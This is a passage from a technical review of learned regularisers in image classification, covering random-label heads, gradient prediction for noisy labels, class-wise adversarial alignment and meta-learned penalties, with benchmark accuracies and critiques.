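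Correct-N-Contrast runs the opposite risk because it pulls exceptions towards the rest of their class. This helps the network recognise cows on sand, but a cow on grass mislabelled "camel" would also look like an exception, so the method would pull it towards the real camels. Its benchmarks mostly test shortcuts, not wrong labels, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

Feldman and Zhang's experiments did not include a same-label constraint, but their 1,462 test images would be good for measuring its effect. If the constraint helps a network extend what it memorises, accuracy on those images should rise more than accuracy on the rest of the test set. If it only moves the representations of the memorised training images, accuracy on those 1,462 images should stay the same or fall.

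## Can the penalty itself be learned?

Yes, part of a network can learn what to penalise, and several methods that do this have raised accuracy. However, most of them do not compare same-label inputs, and the clearest gains come on data with wrong labels. A fixed formula treats all differences between two images of cows alike, whether they are in the breed or in the grass behind the animal. A learned penalty could in principle pick out the differences that harm accuracy on new data.

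The methods differ in what the trained part does:

| Trained part | What it learns to do | Does it compare same-label inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label head | Predict an arbitrary label for each training image from its hidden representation | No |
| Gradient predictor | Predict the correction to the classifier from the image alone | No |
| Class-wise discriminators | Tell which source an image came from, separately for each class | Yes |
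| Weight regulariser | Choose which classifier weights to shrink, so as to help on other domains | No |
| Feature critic | Score hidden representations, so that lowering the score helps on other domains | No |

### A head that predicts random labels

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, turn the random-label test into a penalty. They attach a small extra classifier, called a head, to a network that is learning the true labels. The procedure is:

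1. Before training, give every image a second label, drawn at random from a large set. It never changes.
2. At each step, run a mini-batch through the encoder. The ordinary classifier and the head both read the hidden representation.
3. Update the head to predict the random labels, using cross-entropy. This loss does not affect the encoder.
4. Update the ordinary classifier with cross-entropy on the true labels.
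5. Update the encoder with that same cross-entropy plus λ times a penalty on the head's success:

penalty = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the head gives to the image's random label. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.99. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward the head's success, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The ImageNet experiment used 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images share each one. These images have nothing in common, so the head can predict their labels well only if the hidden representation identifies individual images. The encoder was a vision transformer with 12 blocks, trained on the true labels without the penalty. By the end of training, a single-layer head predicted about 70% of the random labels. A head trained on the encoder with its random starting weights failed, so the encoder must have acquired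 the identifying information during training.

With λ = 10,000, test accuracy peaked at 68.5%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points, while training accuracy fell. Using ten heads, each with its own set of random labels, raised test accuracy to 69.2%. This λ is less extreme than it looks, because a head that guesses among 100,000 labels has a penalty of only 0.00001 per image.

An extra loss might help for reasons unrelated to memorisation, for example by changing the scale of the representations. To check this, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels at every epoch, so the head had nothing stable to learn but the penalty still acted on the encoder. Test accuracy did not improve at any λ and fell when λ was large. This is good evidence that the gain came from removing information about individual images.

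### When removing that information does harm

On CIFAR-100, the same penalty left training accuracy unchanged but lowered test accuracy, even at small values of λ. This happened in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the type of network.

Becker and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the difference. With many images per class, a network that cannot memorise has to use features that the class really shares, but with few images, the shared features may be accidents of the sample. The penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large fraction of the images, which supports this explanation. On a version of ImageNet with some deliberately rare classes, a network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. This fits Feldman's argument that a learner has to memorise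 rare examples, and it counts against the hope that discouraging memorisation will help most when data are scarce.

Part of the penalty's harm on CIFAR-100 arises because some test images are near-copies of training images, which rewards memorising. The penalty did less damage on a cleaned version of the dataset.

When 10% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, the learned penalty improved test accuracy substantially. The network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still most of the right ones. However, dropout, label smoothing and weight decay gave similar improvements in the same setting, and strong weight decay brought the head's accuracy close to zero. The learned penalty is therefore more valuable as a research tool that can act on one chosen layer than as a replacement for ordinary regularisation.

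### Memorising before the head

An encoder can fully satisfy this penalty and still memorise. The lookup encoder from earlier maps every training image to its class point, so the head cannot tell images of the same class apart. On ImageNet, the head could give only one answer per class, and its best answer would be right for about two of the 1,281 images in the class.

Something similar happened in the trained networks. When the penalty acted on the last of the 12 blocks, heads attached to blocks 2 to 6 became more accurate than without it. Becker and colleagues think the network turned details of individual images into class information before they reached the penalised head. Penalising all 12 blocks stopped this shift, but test accuracy no longer improved.

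They also froze a penalised encoder and trained a new head on the same random labels. The new head reached 14.65% accuracy, compared with about 70% without the penalty. They read this as evidence that the penalty removes memorisation instead of hiding it. That reading is mostly fair for the last layer, though 14.65% is still thousands of times better than guessing. But the new head reads the same layer as the old one, so this test cannot rule out memorisation in earlier layers.

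It is also unclear how closely the head's accuracy corresponds to memorising a label. On CIFAR-100, an image's average random-label accuracy correlated only weakly (0.08) with its Feldman score, although repeated measurements of random-label accuracy agreed well (about 0.9). The head measures whether a representation identifies an image, while Feldman's score measures whether the network had to train on that image to predict its label correctly. A representation can identify an image even when the network didn't need to train on it to get the label right.

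### Predicting gradients without the labels

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, try to limit how much the weights can store about wrong labels. Let H be the uncertainty of a label once we know the image, and I the information about the labels that the weights store per example beyond what the images reveal, both in bits. They prove that the error rate r on the K-class training set satisfies

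r ≥ (H − I − h(r)) / log₂(K − 1)

where h(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. Suppose we change 80% of the digit labels in MNIST, each to a random wrong digit. H is then 3.26 bits. A network that stores nothing about the noise must get at least 80% of these training labels wrong, while one that stores a single bit per example could get as few as 40.5% wrong.

Their method keeps the labels away from the classifier. A second network, the gradient predictor, stands between them:

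1. The classifier computes class probabilities ŷ for a mini-batch. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for its scores would be ŷ − y, where y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.
2. The predictor receives the images without their labels and outputs its own class probabilities q. The predicted gradient is ŷ − q.
3. Update the classifier using the predicted gradient instead of the real one.
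4. Update the predictor to bring its gradient closer to the real one, with an extra penalty β · ‖ŷ − q‖² on the size of its prediction.

For example, suppose a cat is mislabelled "truck", and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to truck. The real gradient is (0.6, −0.6), which would push the classifier towards "truck". A predictor that has learned how most cats are labelled might output (0.9, 0.1). The predicted gradient is then (−0.3, 0.3), which pushes the classifier towards "cat".

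The difference between the real and predicted gradients is q − y. The predictor is therefore a classifier trained on the noisy labels, and the main classifier learns from its predictions. The method does not compare same-label inputs, and it works only if the predictor does not memorise the wrong labels and pass them on. The proof that the classifier receives no label noise assumes that the predictor does not depend on the labels, but the predictor is trained on them. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that penalising the size of the predicted gradient was essential for preventing memorisation.

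These are the test accuracies with a squared-error predictor. In the last column, the predictor starts from the best network trained with cross-entropy:

| Data | Cross-entropy | Gradient prediction | Gradient prediction, pretrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 92.7% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | 85.2% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 81.0% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
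| CIFAR-10, 60% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 38.8% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 44.9% | 58.4% | 59.2% |
| Clothing photographs, about 40% (natural errors) | 68.9% | 70.3% | 71.4% |

The gains were large at moderate noise but small on the naturally noisy photographs, where a rival loss function did about as well (71.2%). The predictor can also find suspect labels, because its gradient differs most from the real one when a label is wrong. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, where the label errors swapped similar classes such as cats and dogs, the difference was larger for the mislabelled image in about 91% of comparisons with a correctly labelled one.

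Harutyunyan and colleagues had first tried the predictor as a true penalty, added to cross-entropy:

penalty = ‖h‖² · ‖y − q‖²

The encoder can lower the penalty only by shrinking the hidden representation h, so the penalty had little effect. On MNIST with 80% wrong labels, the penalty raised accuracy from 87.2% to 89.3%, while replacing the gradient raised accuracy to as much as 97.7%. The success of gradient prediction is therefore not evidence that a learned penalty on representations works.

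Later methods did much better under heavy noise. The logarithmic pair penalty of Yi and colleagues scored 81.65% on CIFAR-10 when only about 19% of the labels were correct, while gradient prediction scored about 44% at a similar noise level. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, went on to measure how much information each training example adds to a network. He also studied how one network learns from another's outputs, which is close to what the classifier does here.

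### One discriminator per class

Adversarial alignment is the one approach here that is clearly a same-label constraint. It needs training data from several domains. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train a separate discriminator for each class, a small network that predicts which domain an image came from. The steps are:

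1. Run images from all the training domains through the encoder.
2. Update the classifier to predict their classes.
3. Pass the representations of each class to that class's discriminator, and update it to predict their domains more accurately.
4. Send the discriminators' gradients back to the encoder multiplied by −1, so that the encoder's update makes their predictions worse. Add this to the usual cross-entropy gradient.

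For C domains, a class's discriminator maximises the sum, over the domains, of the average log probability it gives the correct domain, and the encoder minimises the same sum. Against an optimal discriminator, the lowest value the encoder can reach is −C · ln C, or −3.30 for three domains. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that the encoder reaches this value only when the class's representations have the same distribution in every domain.

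This is looser than a pairwise penalty, because brown cows and white cows can have different representations as long as each domain contains the same mixture of them. It also has the weakness that Mahajan and colleagues demonstrated, that a network can match these distributions exactly and still fail on a new domain.

A class with few images gives its discriminator little to learn from, and it may overfit. To counter this, Li, Tian and colleagues add another discriminator that covers all the classes together, with weights that make each class count equally. These are the accuracies on a held-out domain, averaged over four choices of that domain:

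| Training | Rotated digits | VLCS (photographs from four collections) | PACS (four image styles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 85.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| One discriminator that ignores class | 87.4% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| One discriminator per class | 86.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Per class, plus the weighted one | 88.2% | 69.6% | 68.9% |

On the rotated digits, where each class had only 80 to 160 training images per domain, the class-wise discriminators alone did worse than the discriminator that ignores class.

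The gain of almost four points on PACS is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. Another group trained the same type of network with cross-entropy on all the domains pooled, and it scored 68.7%, nearly as much as the adversarial method. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's careful comparison, the method (called C-DANN there) scored slightly below output-only training on average.

### Information that a discriminator misses

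Information can remain in a representation even when a discriminator does no better than chance at detecting it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) tested this by trying to remove a writer's demographic attribute from representations of text. After 50 epochs, the discriminator was right 49.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new discriminator of the same design on the same data, and it was right 56.0% of the time.

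The encoder is trained only against the current discriminator, so a new discriminator trained on the fixed encoder can find information that the first one missed. This happened in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), where the adversary's predictions gradually lost their correlation with the attribute during training, but a simple linear classifier fitted afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of information about it.

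Part of the reason is that the label and the attribute are often correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a linear case in which they are correlated among the examples closest to the decision boundary. There, the discriminator can be equally accurate whether or not the representation still contains the unwanted feature. If most cows stand on grass, information about the cow is also information about the grass, so an encoder cannot remove all information about the grass without losing some about the cow.

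Class-wise alignment is also difficult because a class can contain several distinct groups. *Guidance Not Obstruction* (2024) found that even with alignment methods, separate clusters for each domain remained inside individual classes. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) argues that adversarial networks struggle to match whole distributions of this kind, and proposes aligning the groups within each class one at a time. Adversarial classifiers are also hard to train. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) lists vanishing and unstable gradients among their known problems, and modifies the loss to reduce them.

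### Learning a penalty from held-out domains

A more ambitious approach is meta-learning, which trains the network for one step with the penalty, measures whether accuracy improved on other data, and adjusts the penalty accordingly.

Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *MetaReg*, learn a penalty on the weights θ of the last layers:

penalty = Σ φᵢ · |θᵢ|

Each weight has its own coefficient φᵢ. A positive coefficient shrinks the weight and a negative one enlarges it. To learn the coefficients:

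1. Train an encoder on all the training domains and freeze it. Train a separate classifier on top of it for each domain.
2. Pick two domains, a and b, and copy the classifier for a.
3. Take several gradient steps with the copy on data from a, using cross-entropy plus the penalty.
4. Measure the copy's cross-entropy on data from b, without the penalty.
5. Work out how each φᵢ affected that result, by differentiating back through all the steps, and adjust the coefficients to lower it.
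6. Repeat with other pairs of domains. Then fix the coefficients and train a new classifier on all the domains with the penalty.

The learned penalty raised average accuracy on PACS from 69.3% to 72.6% with AlexNet, from 79.9% to 81.7% with a ResNet-18, and from 82.6% to 83.6% with a ResNet-50. The gain depended on learning the coefficients. In a test on paintings with the ResNet-18, accuracy was 79.9% without a penalty, 79.7% with every coefficient set to 1, and 83.7% with learned coefficients. The penalty is not computed from hidden representations, so these results are not direct evidence about whether same-label inputs should share them.

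Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, come closer, because their penalty acts on the encoder's output. A small network called the critic reads each hidden representation and returns a non-negative number, and the penalty is the average over the mini-batch. Each step goes like this:

1. Split the training domains at random into two sets, one for training and one for validation.
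2. Compute the encoder weights that would result from a step on the training set with cross-entropy alone (old), and those after a further step that lowers the critic's penalty (new).
3. Measure cross-entropy on the validation set with both versions, and compute

meta-loss = tanh(loss with new weights − loss with old weights)

4. Update the encoder with cross-entropy plus the critic's penalty, the classifier with cross-entropy, and the critic to lower the meta-loss.

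If the penalty reduces the validation loss from 1.2 to 1.1, the meta-loss is about −0.1, and the critic's update reinforces whatever produced that improvement. The tanh limits the influence of unusually large changes.

The main version of the critic scores each input separately and doesn't receive its label. It could in principle learn to favour representations near a few fixed points, much as the centre loss does, but nothing requires it to. A critic that read pairs of same-label inputs, and whose updates depended on held-out images, would be a learned version of the original proposal, but none of the methods described here uses one.

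On PACS with AlexNet, the critic raised accuracy from 68.7% to 70.4%. Li, Yang and colleagues also ran MetaReg, using slightly less training data than the original experiment. They got 69.9%, a gain of 1.2 points instead of the 3.3 originally reported. On rotated digits, the critic raised accuracy from about 95.1% to 96.4%, and MetaReg scored just below the pooled baseline.

A harder test used four new image collections whose classes the encoder had never seen. A simple classifier fitted to the frozen encoder's output averaged 42.3% accuracy with the critic, 40.3% with pooled training and 38.7% with an encoder trained only on ImageNet. On textures, however, the ImageNet encoder was better, with 41.7% against 38.9%.

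These improvements are modest, and better ordinary training has since surpassed some of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50, trained only on its outputs, scored 85.7% on PACS, two points above the ResNet-50 trained with MetaReg's learned penalty.

### Few domains, and a higher cost

A penalty learned from held-out domains can overfit to them. With three training domains, as in the PACS experiments, MetaReg has only six ordered pairs of domains to learn from, and the critic has only three ways to hold out one domain. Adding images to each domain does not increase these numbers. *Learning an Explicit Hyperparameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks* (2021) uses the critic as its baseline and regularises it by limiting the range of its output and keeping its weights close to their starting values.

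The critic's validation domains are also held out only briefly. A new random split at the next step may put them in the training set, so the encoder eventually fits all of them. On rotated digits, Li, Yang and colleagues found that the meta-loss began above zero, when the untrained critic did harm, then fell below zero and finally settled at zero. They conclude that the encoder had learned all it could from the critic. The encoder may instead have already fitted the validation domains, leaving no loss for the critic to reduce. Using one domain only to update the critic, and never to train the encoder, would distinguish the two explanations.

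A helpful score on the validation domains does not ensure that the two losses work together. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) points out that the critic's gradients may conflict with those of the supervised loss and make the network worse.

All of these methods require more computation than a fixed formula. Gradient prediction trains a second network, which on CIFAR was as large as the classifier. The random-label head needs one output per random label, so giving each ImageNet image a unique label would take almost 1.3 million outputs. Becker and colleagues tried this but consider it too computationally demanding for regular use. Class-wise alignment needs as many discriminators as there are classes. Meta-learning has to differentiate through training steps, which is why Balaji and colleagues freeze the encoder and learn a penalty only for the layers above it.

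Reusing a learned penalty can reduce the amount of meta-learning needed. A penalty learned from 10% of the PACS data, then used to train on the rest without further meta-learning, gave 82.9% accuracy on paintings, compared with 83.7% for a penalty learned from all the data.
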